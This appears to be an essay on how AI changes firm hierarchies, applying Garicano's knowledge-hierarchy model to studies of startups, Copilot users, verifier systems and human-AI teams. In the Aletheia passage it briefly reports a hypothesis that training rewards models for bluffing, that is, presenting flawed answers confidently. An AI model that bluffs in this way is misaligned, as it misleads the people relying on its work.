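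Ewens and Giroud tested whether companies have fewer layers after they adopt AI. They measured adoption by the share of a company's job advertisements that ask for AI skills, and compared each of 1,491 companies with itself over time. When that share rose by ten percentage points, the company had about 6 percent fewer layers, which is roughly two thirds of a layer in a typical company with eleven. They also found fewer layers using three other measures of AI adoption. All four results reach only the 10 percent level of statistical significance, a weak standard, partly because a company's layers change little from year to year.

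Ewens and Giroud call their results correlations. Job advertisements show which companies hire AI specialists, but a company can hire them without giving its other staff any AI to work with. Cost cutting could also explain the pattern, since a company under pressure might hire AI engineers and dismiss middle managers in the same year. In the revised version of their paper, they find that companies facing greater competitive threats have flatter hierarchies.

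Companies were also removing layers long before modern AI. Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf documented the trend in about 300 large American firms between 1986 and 1999, and Wulf and Maria Guadalupe later attributed it to competition. More recently, *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Korn Ferry in which about 41 percent of employees said their companies had cut management layers in the previous year. That figure doesn't show how much of the cutting was due to AI.

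Even if AI were proven to reduce layers in firms, Garicano's explanation would not be the only one that fits. In Radner's model and in Bolton and Dewatripont's, layers exist because people can process only so much information, so technology that processes it more efficiently also makes layers less necessary.

### Startups that began with AI

New companies may show the effects of AI more clearly than older ones, whose organization charts predate it. In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) studied startups built around AI, drawn from the startup programme Y Combinator and other venture-backed American firms. Compared with other startups in the same industry and cohort, the AI-native firms had about 15 percent smaller shares of both managers and entry-level workers, and 13 percent larger shares of engineers. Their hierarchies were half a seniority level flatter, yet investors valued them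 about as highly as the others.

The difference in size between AI and non-AI startups depends heavily on the firms' age. According to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, among Y Combinator startups, the average AI firm had about 13 workers and the average non-AI firm had 42. Once Kim and Koning adjusted for industry and cohort, the AI startups were only 25 percent smaller, and in the broader sample the gap was 12 percent. AI startups are presumably newer on average and have had less time to hire.

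Comparing firms within a cohort removes much of this problem, but it doesn't remove selection bias. Engineers who like small teams may be the most likely to found AI companies. A smaller company also needs fewer managers, whatever technology it uses. Kim and Koning describe their findings as correlations.

The model predicts fewer managers when learning gets easier, but it doesn't predict fewer entry-level workers, because wider spans of control should make production workers a larger share of the organization. Kim and Koning's explanation is that many of these startups sell products in which AI does the work. At FazeShift, for example, a team of ten handles invoicing and collections that would normally take a much larger staff. Startups that built AI into their products had about ten fewer employees than comparable firms. Those whose job advertisements mentioned AI coding tools were not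 smaller, once Kim and Koning adjusted for other differences. If AI takes over the bottom layer, the remaining employees will look senior and the hierarchy flat only because the organization chart doesn't include the AI.

Established companies may be changing differently. Ewens and Giroud cite work by Tania Babina and colleagues, who found that firms that advertise more AI jobs tend to have a larger share of junior staff.

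Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, describe a current labour market with leaner startups, flatter organization charts, and steady or rising demand for experienced managers. They think this is because AI is already good at many tasks but still poor at coordinating, though they do not test this interpretation. If they are right, managers do something valuable besides answering hard questions, and freely copied expertise alone will not replace them.

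### Developers with a coding assistant

The strongest evidence that AI causes people to work together differently comes from individual software developers. GitHub, a platform for writing and sharing software, gave the maintainers of top open-source projects free access to its AI coding assistant, Copilot. Maintainers write code, review other people's contributions and handle support requests, so they are partly production workers and partly problem solvers. GitHub used a secret ranking to decide who qualified, so developers could not manipulate their position, and those just above and just below the cutoff should have been much alike.

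*Generative AI and Distributed Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) used this cutoff to study 187,489 maintainers over two years. Those with free access spent a larger share of their activity on coding and a smaller share on project management. The project management share fell by 24.9 percent, according to a summary by MIT Sloan. It fell mainly because maintainers did less problem solving with other people. The changes were larger among less able developers, and the effects were strongest in the first year, Hoffmann says in GitHub's *Inside the research*.

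This is good evidence of causation for maintainers near the cutoff, because neither cost cutting nor the age of a project is likely to change abruptly at a secret threshold. GitHub helped fund the research and employs one of the researchers, but with this method, that could have had little effect on the result.

A later version, *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2024), suggests that AI could flatten hierarchies. The data cannot confirm this, because maintainers both ask for help and give it. Those with Copilot may have needed less help, as the model predicts when learning gets easier. They may also have given less, because coding had become quicker and more rewarding than answering questions. In that case, somebody would still have to answer other contributors' questions. Open-source projects also have few formal layers to remove, so even a large change in how maintainers spend their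 time is weak evidence of what a company would do with its managers.

### Cheaper learning and free learning

Expertise did not become free in any of these organizations. ERP was typically a manufacturer's largest investment in information technology, and plant managers still had to know what to do with the figures. Developers using Copilot still had to judge whether the suggested code was good. Even the AI-native startups rely heavily on engineers whose skills took years to learn.

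In these studies, the cost of learning fell but stayed above zero, so firms still saved money by teaching rare solutions to only a few people. Data from these firms therefore cannot show how they would organize without that saving.

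## What happens in the model when learning becomes free?

In Garicano's model, an organization pays the learning cost, c, for every worker it teaches, whereas an AI developer pays for training once, however many copies use it. According to Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many*, developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of specialized chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen.

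If training a model costs K per unit of knowledge and that cost is divided equally among N copies, each copy's learning cost is c = K/N, which approaches zero as N grows. Suppose K is 20, where 1 is the output of one fully productive worker, and teaching one person the same unit of knowledge costs 0.02. Training the model then costs 1,000 times as much as teaching one person, so a firm with only a handful of jobs to fill would do better to teach people. With 1,000 copies, the model costs the same per copy as teaching a person, and with 100,000 it costs a hundredth as much.

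### From five layers to one

The table applies Garicano's formulas to these falling costs, with predictability (λ) at 1 and the helping cost (h) at 0.2. Garicano wrote the formulas for human organizations, so the figures are derived from his theory, not from observations of AI systems. The last column compares output per member with what a worker would net alone.

| Copies sharing the cost | Learning cost per copy (c) | Span of control | Problems passed up | Layers needed to solve 99.9% | Gain from the hierarchy |
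|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 6.6 | 76% | 5 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 52 | 10% | 3 | 3.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 502 | 1% | 2 | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.0002 | 5,002 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.03% |

The number of layers depends on the share of problems each layer leaves unsolved. With a span of control s, production workers pass up 1/(hs) of problems, and each higher layer passes up 1/s of those it receives. After L layers, counting production workers as the first, the unsolved share is 1/(hs^L). At c = 0.02, two layers leave 0.19 percent unsolved, so the organization needs a third to solve 99.9 percent. At c = 0.0002, production workers just reach that target without help. Garicano's own formula for the number of layers gives these answers only if the count includes the production layer.

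Production workers in the last row know about 25 times as much as those in the first, yet training each of them costs about a fortieth as much, because the price of a unit of knowledge has fallen a thousandfold. In the formulas, some problem solvers remain as long as c is above zero. At c = 0.0002 there would still be one for every 5,000 production workers. But the hierarchy would raise output by only 0.03 percent, so even a small overhead that the model ignores would make a firm drop it.

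### When asking gets cheaper too

A fall in the helping cost has the opposite effect. If c stays at 0.02 and h falls from 0.2 to 0.02, production workers end up knowing almost nothing, and the share of problems they pass up rises from about 10 percent to 93 percent.

When c is small, λ/c is much larger than ln h in the formula for the span, so the share of problems passed up is close to c/(λh). Whether this share rises or falls therefore depends on whether c or h falls faster. If both fall tenfold, to c = 0.002 and h = 0.02, production workers still pass up about 10 percent of problems.

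However, copying lowers only one of the two costs. Each new copy reduces K/N, but every question still takes h of a helper's time. Faster chips don't obviously help either, because h in the model is the helper's time relative to the time it takes to work on a problem, and faster chips shorten both. An organization that grew from 1,000 copies to 100,000 and still wanted to pass a tenth of its problems up to helpers would need some other way to cut h a hundredfold, such as a shared memory that spares the helper from reading everything the first copy has read. Without a reduction in h, adding copies moves the organization down the table.

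### Copying is more than a very low price

The table makes hierarchy look better than it should in one respect. It counts K/N as a cost that the organization pays again for each additional learner, but dividing the training cost this way is only an accounting convention. Suppose a firm with 100 copies trains a better model for its problem solvers. Once the weights exist, the firm can also give them to its production workers at no further training cost, and it should do so as long as the better model costs no more to run. Production workers would then solve the rare problems themselves, and the problem solvers, with nobody left to help, could take on problems of their own.

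The five-layer hierarchy in the first row is therefore right for 100 people who each cost 0.2 to teach, but copies do best in a single layer, however few there are. The table still applies wherever each extra learner costs something, such as when people study with a cheap AI tutor or a vendor charges for every copy that uses a skill.

The firm still has to decide how much to teach the model. With N copies, it maximizes N × F(z) − Kz, where F(z) is the share of problems that knowledge z covers. Dividing by N gives F(z) − (K/N)z. This is the problem facing Garicano's worker with nobody to ask, except that the cost of learning falls from c to K/N, which is very low with many copies. The share of problems left unsolved is K/(λN), or 20 percent with 100 copies and 0.02 percent with 100,000. These problems have solutions, but they come up too rarely to justify the cost of training the model to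 solve them.

Running more copies of a model makes it worthwhile to train the model further, so each copy is also better. Epoch AI argues that doubling a developer's computing power can more than double output, because the developer can both run more copies and improve each one, although further training eventually stops helping.

### Can an identical copy help?

A worker in the model gets help only from someone who can solve problems that she can't. A copy with the same weights can solve only the same problems she can, so asking it uses up time h without producing an answer. This argument fits AI models only roughly, because it assumes that a worker either has a solution or lacks it. An AI model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can fail on one attempt at a problem and succeed on another.

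If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An AI model that solves a problem one time in five has an 89 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, whereas Garicano's worker would gain nothing from trying again.

The effect can be large. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on easy and medium geometry problems. The model solved 52 percent of them in a single attempt when it always chose the most likely next word. When it made 16 attempts with some randomness, at least one was right for 90 percent of the problems.

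The formula overestimates the share of problems solved, though, if it uses a model's average success rate. A model with an even chance on every problem solves 75 percent of them within two attempts. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half has the same average success rate, but it stays at 50 percent however many attempts it makes. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that differences in difficulty always keep the real curve below the one the formula predicts from the average. With more attempts, the share solved at least once rises toward 1 − π₀, where π₀ is the share of problems that the model never solves. Identical agents also tend to reason alike. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) measured the similarity of their written reasoning and found that it increased with team size.

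Someone must also pick the right attempt. If a model gives the correct answer to a problem 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, sixteen attempts will almost certainly include a correct one, but a vote among them will probably choose the wrong answer. Adding more attempts to the vote makes that more likely. Bay and Yearick find that voting gives nearly all of its benefit within a few dozen attempts.

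A reliable test solves this difficulty, as when a programmer can run the code or a proof checker can confirm each step. A test that accepts some wrong answers solves only part of it. Suppose one attempt in ten is right, and the test accepts every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts ten right answers and nine wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about 53 percent of the time, and more attempts don't raise that share. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work on code in which such errors limited the accuracy of repeated attempts, and the best number of attempts was often small.

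Further attempts at a problem aren't help in Garicano's sense, because each one starts from the beginning and takes a full unit of production time, while h is only the time needed to explain a known solution. The copy that failed could make these attempts itself, so they don't require a layer above it. Other copies can make them at the same time to reduce the wait.

### A fresh look at finished work

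Identical copies of a model have a better reason to consult each other, which is to check each other's work. Aletheia, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, divides its work among a generator, a verifier and a reviser, all of which call the same Gemini model. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) say they built it this way because the model, when given a finished answer without the reasoning behind it, could recognize flaws it had overlooked while writing. They suggest that the model may overlook these flaws because training rewards it for bluffing, or because a long chain of reasoning lends misleading support to a wrong conclusion.

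Aletheia scored 93 percent on 30 Olympiad-level problems. Deep Think, which uses the same base model without this division of work, scored lower even when it used more computing time, so Aletheia's advantage can't come only from more attempts. Aletheia also gave no answer more often. It answered fewer than 60 percent of a set of doctoral-level exercises, and more than 82 percent of those answers were right.

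Changing how checkers are organized can matter as much as adding more of them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes OSVerify, a system in which one agent proposes possible errors in a proof and another judges whether each is real. In one comparison, every method used the same fairly weak model, so the differences in performance came from how its copies were used. Each method could reject at most 5 percent of valid proofs. On solutions to problems from the Putnam, an American university competition, a single judge could stay within that limit only by accepting everything. A vote of 16 judges rejected 38 percent of the invalid solutions, and OSVerify rejected 70 percent.

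Liu also reports that OSVerify, running on an older model, found an error that newer models had missed in twelve rounds of checks. The error was in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. Liu helped develop OSVerify and chose which cases to describe, so the comparison on labelled proofs is better evidence than this anecdote.

A model does not necessarily review its work better in a new session. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. On a measure that combines errors found with false alarms avoided, the same model scored 28.6 percent when reviewing in a new session and 27.1 percent when reviewing in the session that had produced the work. The difference could easily be chance. The model also did not see the original request in the new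 session, which may have caused it to miss some errors.

Of all the errors that two sessions of the same model found, both sessions caught only about half. Two fresh reviews by the same model together found 42.7 percent of the planted errors, while one such review and one by a different model found 56.7 percent. Song can't tell whether the second model helped because it was different or because it was better, since two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair.

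These results are consistent with the model's claim that a copy adds no knowledge, but they contradict the conclusion that asking a copy is useless. A verifier with the same weights can catch a mistake that the first copy could have recognized but didn't. This helps a good deal with long proofs, but apparently little with the documents in Song's test.

### Problems that no copy can solve

Repeated attempts also show roughly where a model's knowledge ends. In October 2025, a researcher at Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that the share of problems solved at least once grew more and more slowly and seemed to level off below 50 percent. Pooling every available run of every model raised that share to 57 percent. GPT-5's successors solve far harder problems, but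 more copies of GPT-5 would not have solved the rest of the set.

The boundary between unsolvable and expensive problems is blurred. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts would most likely fail 1,000 times in a row, and would need about 7,000 attempts for an even chance of success. An organization with a small computing budget would therefore call the problem unsolvable, even though one with a large budget could solve it at a high cost.

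Several kinds of problem lie beyond the boundary. Some have known solutions but came up too rarely to be worth training anyone for. Others depend on a fact about one shop or one customer that no copy has observed. Still others have no solution that any human or machine has found yet. Copying can't help with this last kind, because c is the cost of handing over a solution that already exists. Garicano's model doesn't include the cost of finding a new one, so setting c to zero doesn't imply anything about how hard discovery is.

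The same distinction applies to training methods. Developers often improve a model by letting it attempt problems and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that models before such training could already produce many of the right answers given 128 or 1,024 attempts. In those cases, training distributes knowledge by making every copy reliably solve problems that a copy previously solved only occasionally. If every attempt at a problem fails, there is nothing to reinforce, so somebody has to supply the first solution. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) therefore adds a teacher's worked solutions for problems at or just past the boundary of what the model can solve, lets the model practise, and then measures the boundary again.

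AI systems can now do that themselves. Liu describes how Danus, a system in which a Claude model directs workers based on GPT-5.5, tackled a question about matroids, which are structures that generalize the idea of independence in geometry. The mathematician Ronnie Cheng had just answered the question but held back his paper so that Liu could see whether AI systems would find their own proof. GPT-5.5 Pro on its own had made no progress. Seven workers spent about five days proving 3,157 intermediate facts, and the final proof needed 499 of them. In a later run by a successor system on a different problem, the proof used 4 of 273 facts. The copies began with the same knowledge, but each could build on the facts the others proved.

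Most searches find nothing. Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it resolved four open questions without human help. In October 2026, a stronger internal model at OpenAI attempted about 4,000 problems and produced 372 families of results, according to Liu. Even a successful search may miss further results it could have found. When Liu and colleagues asked a system to test one conjecture about matroids, it found a counterexample in about five hours. The mathematicians who studied the counterexample turned it into a general method, which also disproved a second conjecture that nobody had asked the system about.

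Costs change completely once a search succeeds. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and written in about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. Before then, a million copies of the model would all have been searching without the answer. Now a developer can include the method in the next model's training, and every copy of that model will start with it.

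## How do firms change when people work beside identical AI agents?

In Garicano's model, an AI agent that gets stuck has no reason to ask an identical copy for help, because both know the same things. But it can get help from a person who knows more, and it can help a person who knows less. Ide and Talamàs work out which of these teams firms would form and what each person would earn. They circulated drafts in 2024 and published the final version in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025.

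In their model, a person's knowledge z is the share of problems she can solve alone, between 0 and 1, and she cannot learn more. One unit of computing power runs one AI agent, which can do any job a person can. Every agent has the same fixed knowledge. Firms have at most two layers.

Production workers who can solve a share z of problems ask a problem solver about the rest, 1 − z. If each question takes a fraction h of her time, she can help n workers, where h·n·(1 − z) = 1. Suppose h is 0.5 and the workers are AI agents that can solve 85 percent of problems. Then n is 1/(0.5 × 0.15), so one person can supervise about 13.3 agents. Together the agents get stuck on two problems, each of which takes half of her time.

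If she can solve 97 percent of all problems, the team produces 12.9 units of output. Her firm pays 11.3 to rent the agents, which is what they would produce without her. Some agents in the economy always work alone, so competition pushes every agent's rent to what it could produce alone. She earns the remaining 1.6, well above the 0.97 she would produce by herself.

### Three new kinds of firm

Before AI, a firm in this model is either one person working alone or a team of people with a more knowledgeable person above them. With AI, an agent can also work alone, agents can be the production workers under a human problem solver, as in the example, or an agent can be the problem solver for a team of people. If the AI from the example supports people who can solve 30 percent of problems on their own, it can answer questions from 2.9 of them. With its help, each person solves 85 percent of her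 problems and earns 0.55 after the firm pays the agent's rent.

The list includes no firm with AI in both layers because, as Ide and Talamàs explain, an AI problem solver would know the answers to exactly the problems that the AI workers can already solve. An all-AI team of 13.3 workers and one problem solver uses 14.3 units of computing power and produces 11.3, while the same agents working separately would produce 12.2. The firm loses what the idle problem solver could have produced, so it does worse whenever computing power has a price. If computing power were free, the extra layer would cost nothing, but it still wouldn't help the workers solve more problems.

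The conclusion depends on how the model describes knowledge. In the model, an agent either can or cannot solve a problem, so neither a second attempt nor a fresh look at finished work ever helps, although both often help real AI systems. Ide and Talamàs also assume that an agent uses the same amount of computing power on every problem. They said in their June 2024 draft that AI models worked this way, which was fair at the time. Many AI models now spend much longer on hard problems than on easy ones, so an agent with a larger computing budget may solve a problem that an identical agent with a smaller budget could not.

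### Basic and advanced AI

The effect on people depends on whose work the AI can do. Ide and Talamàs call an AI "basic" if it has the knowledge of a pre-AI production worker, and "advanced" if it has the knowledge of a pre-AI problem solver. The table applies their equations to the two cases that the 2024 draft illustrates, with h at 0.5 and people's knowledge spread evenly between 0 and 1. Pay is measured in output, and one solved problem is worth 1.

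| | Before AI | Basic AI (solves 25%) | Advanced AI (solves 85%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who work as problem solvers | 24% | 63% | 15% |
| Largest span of control | 8.5 | 2.7 | 13.3 |
| Pay of a person who can solve nothing alone | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Pay of a person who can solve 50% | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Pay of a person who can solve 80% | 0.89 | 1.47 | 0.82 |
| Pay of a person who can solve everything | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

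Basic AI agents do routine work cheaply, so many people who used to do that work can earn more by supervising. The least knowledgeable people lose nearly half their pay, even though none of them works with AI. Before AI, their boss could solve 76 percent of problems. The best bosses now supervise AI agents instead, leaving the least knowledgeable people with a boss who can solve only 38 percent.

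Advanced AI supplies cheap problem solvers, so the least knowledgeable third of people now take their questions to an AI, and their pay rises. For those who can solve less than about 19 percent of problems, the AI can solve more problems than their old bosses could. For the rest of that third, it can solve fewer, but they still gain because it costs less. People who can solve between 63 and 95 percent of problems lose. They include the best production workers and many of the less knowledgeable managers, whose skills the AI has made less scarce. With these numbers, the least knowledgeable people start to gain once the AI can solve about 71 percent of problems.

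People at the very top gain in both cases. A person who can solve every problem has time to answer 1/h questions, which is two here. Before AI, she had to give her human workers part of the value of her answers, because other managers also wanted to hire them. AI workers are plentiful, so she pays only what they would produce alone and keeps the rest.

That result becomes harder to believe as the AI improves. If it could solve 99 percent of problems, she would supervise 200 agents and still earn 2, because her span would widen exactly as fast as her advantage shrank. At 100 percent she would have nothing to add, and her pay would suddenly drop to 1. For her pay to stay at 2 until then, the 200 agents would have to recognize the two problems they could not solve and pass her only those, and the hardest 1 percent of problems would have to take no longer to explain than ordinary ones.

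The 2024 draft also predicts that basic AI makes firms "smaller, less productive, and less decentralized", while advanced AI does the opposite. Ide and Talamàs measure decentralization by the span of control, since a manager can supervise a larger team only if its members solve more problems themselves. With advanced AI, the largest firms can consist of one person and a great many agents, which the draft calls "scale without mass". Problem solving in such a firm is decentralized, but the model doesn't include decision rights, so it cannot predict whether that person would let the agents act without her approval.

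### AI that can only advise

Some AI systems can answer questions but cannot carry out a project. In the abstract of the journal version, Ide and Talamàs report that autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while AI that can only give advice benefits the least knowledgeable but leads to lower total output than autonomous AI. In *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, Garicano (2025) calls the extreme case of advisory AI the "Great Compression". If everyone can consult an AI that solves 85 percent of problems, people who could solve 30 percent and 70 percent alone can both solve 85 percent, and their pay converges.

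Ide and Talamàs think this helps reconcile conflicting evidence. Studies in which an assistant helps the weakest workers most, such as the customer-support study, are mostly about AI that advises. Autonomous agents should have different effects, so the fact that chat assistants narrowed productivity gaps is not a good reason to expect agents to narrow pay gaps.

The 2024 draft defined a lack of autonomy differently. AI could take on any number of projects but always needed a person to supply knowledge that only people had, so everyone became a supervisor of AI. With h at 0.5, each person could support two agents. With advanced AI, anyone who knew less than the AI would then earn 1.7, twice the 0.85 she would produce with an adviser of the same quality. In both versions, people's pay is protected because they are essential. But a rule against autonomous AI could have quite different results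 depending on whether it stops agents from starting work or only from finishing it without a person.

### When somebody has to check the AI's work

In Ide and Talamàs's model, an AI agent can detect when it cannot solve a problem. Real AI systems also give wrong answers that look right. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) centers its model on these errors. A firm has production workers and experts, and the experts can solve every problem. The AI takes over tasks up to some level of difficulty and gets a fixed share of them wrong. A worker must check each result and redo the wrong ones.

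Suppose checking takes half as long as doing the task by hand, and redoing it takes 80 percent as long. If the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, each task takes on average 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 58 percent of the original time. The AI saves time as long as its error rate is below (1 − checking time)/(redoing time), which is 62.5 percent here. This standard is surprisingly low because the example assumes that checkers catch every mistake and that checking is fairly quick. If checking took 90 percent as long as doing the work, the limit would fall to 12.5 percent. The limit is also stricter for an AI that can attempt problems beyond the workers' original knowledge, because the firm then has to hire more knowledgeable people to check it.

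A firm that adopts this kind of AI raises its standards for new workers. It needs fewer of them, so requiring each to know more costs less in total, while each question to an expert costs as much as before. Better or more reliable AI strengthens this effect by further reducing the number of workers whose knowledge the firm has to pay for.

If this goes far enough, the firm hires only people who can solve everything, and the expert layer disappears. In the model, this happens when the working time the firm still needs per problem falls to the share of problems its workers could solve before AI. With the same checking costs and the wages Xu and colleagues use in one illustration, workers solve 65 percent of problems before AI. At a 10 percent error rate, the hierarchy collapses once the AI can attempt about 83 percent of problems. If the AI is wrong more than about 19 percent of the time, the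 hierarchy never collapses, however many problems the AI can attempt. It also never collapses if checking takes at least 65 percent as long as doing the work, even if the AI makes no mistakes.

The single layer that remains consists of human experts who check AI output and handle what the AI cannot do, unlike the single layer of copies in Garicano's model. Like the AI-native startups, the firm looks flat partly because its organization chart leaves out the AI.

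Xu and colleagues find that the span of control first narrows and then widens as the AI improves, because it replaces production workers before it reduces the number of questions for experts. The initial dip can be small. With the costs from another of their illustrations and a 10 percent error rate, the span falls from 3.4 workers per expert to about 3.25, then rises to 5.8 when the AI can attempt 80 percent of problems. Still, the dip is one reason demand for experienced staff might hold steady for a while, even if AI eventually flattens firms.

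They also consider three other uses of AI: helping production workers do harder work than they could alone, answering their questions before a human expert does, and helping experts answer faster. In all three cases the firm can hire less knowledgeable workers, the reverse of what happens when AI does the work and people check it.

Xu and colleagues connect this to research by Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, who found that junior employment at firms that adopted generative AI fell by 9 to 10 percent within six quarters, mainly because hiring slowed, while senior employment hardly changed. The model predicts this pattern for firms that use AI to replace routine work, but the finding doesn't show that checking costs are the reason. Firms may simply have fewer tasks for juniors, or may find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss experienced people.

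### Costs that grow with depth

In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026), a deeper hierarchy also directly raises the cost of human work, while the cost of coordinating AI across layers rises no faster. A firm gives a task to AI when AI costs less than human work, after allowing for the risk of errors, legal trouble and damage to the firm's reputation.

The training cost per use again falls as use grows, but the running cost and the risk per use do not. Suppose a person handles a case for $30, while an AI costs $2 a case to run, adds $25 a case in expected risk, and cost $1 million to train. Over 100,000 cases, training adds $10 a case, so the AI costs $37 and the person is cheaper. Over a million cases, training adds only $1 a case, so the AI is cheaper at $28. In the simplest version of the model, the firm then gives all the work to the AI at once,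 because splitting the cases between the AI and people would cost more.

If an organization removes a layer of managers but keeps the same number of production workers, it must widen its spans, meaning the number of people who report directly to each manager. One person at the top can direct 1,000 production workers through two layers of managers if every span is ten. With only one layer of managers, equal spans would have to be about 32.

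Banerjee and colleagues show that AI leaves the cheapest organization with no more layers than before, provided that the firm could remove a layer from any deeper hierarchy without raising its costs. The result depends mostly on that condition. Whether a firm can remove a layer depends on what the layer does, and the model leaves out how problems move up the hierarchy and who has the right to decide. The cost comparison is useful because it gives a reason to replace human layers with AI, or remove them, even if human managers know at least as much as the AI. However, it cannot show that the remaining managers could cope with spans of 32.

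### What competitors cannot rent

In Ide and Talamàs's model, every firm can rent the same AI at the same price, so having it gives no firm an advantage. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that a firm's advantage may then depend more on its own data, how it reorganizes around AI, and employees who know the business well enough to give the AI the right context. Their knowledge of the business would become more valuable as general expertise gets cheaper, but the firm does not fully own it because employees can leave.

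They do not predict whether firms will become larger or smaller. Startups have no old routines to replace and could do more with less money. Large companies may have better access to computing power and closer relations with AI developers. If only a few developers control the best AI, they could charge enough to take most of the gains from the firms that use it. In that case, production might spread across many small companies while most profits went to a few large ones.

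Chatterji and colleagues also note that economists have other explanations for why firms exist, such as asset ownership, the cost of making contracts and the need to monitor teamwork. AI could weaken some of these reasons and strengthen others. The chapter lists research questions, and Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist when it appeared, so its descriptions of what firms might do should not count as evidence that they are doing it.

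### Would there be enough computing power, or enough work?

The results in the table depend on two assumptions about quantity. The first is that there is enough computing power for every person who could usefully work with AI. If people's knowledge is spread evenly, slightly more than 1/h agents per person is sure to be enough. At h = 0.5 and with advanced AI, 100 million people would need about 224 million agents running at once. At h = 0.05 they would need about 2 billion, because a person who answers questions quickly can supervise many more agents. If there were too few agents, firms would compete for them, and the owners of computing power would take part of the gains that go to the most knowledgeable people in the model.

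The second assumption is that there are always more projects worth doing than people and agents to do them. Ide and Talamàs drop it in an extension of the 2024 draft. Once there are more agents than projects, computing power is free, and firms let AI make the first attempt at everything. Anyone who knows less than the AI is out of work. With advanced AI, that would be 85 percent of the people in the example, including the least knowledgeable. In the table, which assumes plentiful projects, the same AI raises the pay of the least knowledgeable by a fifth. In his discussion, Garicano labels the extreme version of this job loss "Full dystopia (or utopia?)".

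A hierarchy survives even then, because people who know more than the AI still solve the problems it cannot. The income from the AI goes to whoever owns the scarce projects, for example by controlling land, patents or access to customers. But the extension fixes the number of projects, and Ide and Talamàs point out that people and AI would have a strong incentive to create new ones. People who know less than the AI would stay unemployed for longer if new projects appeared slowly, but the model cannot show how quickly they would appear.

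### One line of knowledge and one level of AI

Ide and Talamàs's main model and Xu and colleagues' model both rank problems from easy to hard and assume that anyone who can solve a problem can solve every easier one. AI doesn't fit this ranking well, because it may prove a theorem that its supervisor can't follow and then fail at a task she finds trivial. Xu and colleagues cite a study of consultants that describes AI's abilities as a "jagged frontier", with large gains on some tasks and worse results on others. A person can therefore help an AI that solves more problems than she does overall.

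The ranking also affects who can check AI. Xu and colleagues assume that a person must be able to solve a problem to check an answer to it. That is reasonable for a legal opinion, but a computer can check a formal proof that no employee could have found. Where computers can check AI's answers, firms would have less reason to hire workers who know more to supervise it.

Ide and Talamàs's model limits firms to two layers, so a firm has to choose whether its workers get help from AI or from a human manager. Many offices already use both, with employees asking an AI assistant first and a manager only if the assistant can't help. A third layer would let AI take the easier questions without cutting production workers off from the most knowledgeable people, so the model may exaggerate how much workers lose when the best managers start supervising AI.

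Assuming a single level of AI makes sense if every model needs the same computing power, though it seems the most unrealistic simplification, since firms can choose among many models. A firm that could run a strong model on a given chip would have no reason to run a weak one, so only the best model would be in use. The argument fails if the strong model costs more to run. A firm might then let a cheap model try every problem and use the expensive one only when the cheap one fails, which would put AI in both layers.

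## Does hierarchy return if expertise is free to copy but costly to run?

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, but every task a copy performs uses chips and electricity, and a larger model uses more of both. A smaller model can't just copy the larger one's skill, because that skill depends on weights the smaller one doesn't have. So a firm with an excellent large model may still not want to use it for every routine question.

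Developers' prices give an idea of the difference. They charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of a word. The AI company Anthropic lists Claude Haiku 5.5, its small model, at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written, for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Claude Fable 5.2, its large model, costs $8 and $40, or 80 times as much. A task that requires reading 10,000 tokens and writing 2,000 would cost a fifth of a cent with Haiku and 16 cents with Fable.

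Longer reasoning also costs more because it uses more tokens. OpenAI explains that the charge is the rate multiplied by the number of tokens. If Fable wrote 20,000 tokens instead of 2,000, the same task would cost 88 cents.

These prices include profit and perhaps some training costs, so an 80-fold difference in price doesn't necessarily mean an 80-fold difference in computing. But for a firm that rents the models, the price is the running cost.

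### The running cost takes the place of the learning cost

Let r be the extra running cost, per task, of a model that covers one more unit of Garicano's line of problems. A copy that covers z units and works alone nets F(z) − rz, which is Garicano's expression with r in place of the learning cost, c. Unlike the training cost per copy, r doesn't shrink as the firm adds copies, because every copy incurs r on every task.

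The argument for a single layer holds only if the better model costs no more to run. If it costs more, it is cheaper to keep rare skills in the upper layer, as at the support desk.

The analogy with human training is only approximate. A large model usually covers common problems as well as rare ones, so the firm pays for overlapping knowledge, as it does in Garicano's extension where managers must know their subordinates' work. A rented model also costs nothing while idle, so the firm has no reason to make it specialize in either producing or helping, the way people do in Garicano's theory. The same large model can answer a question and then take on a task of its own.

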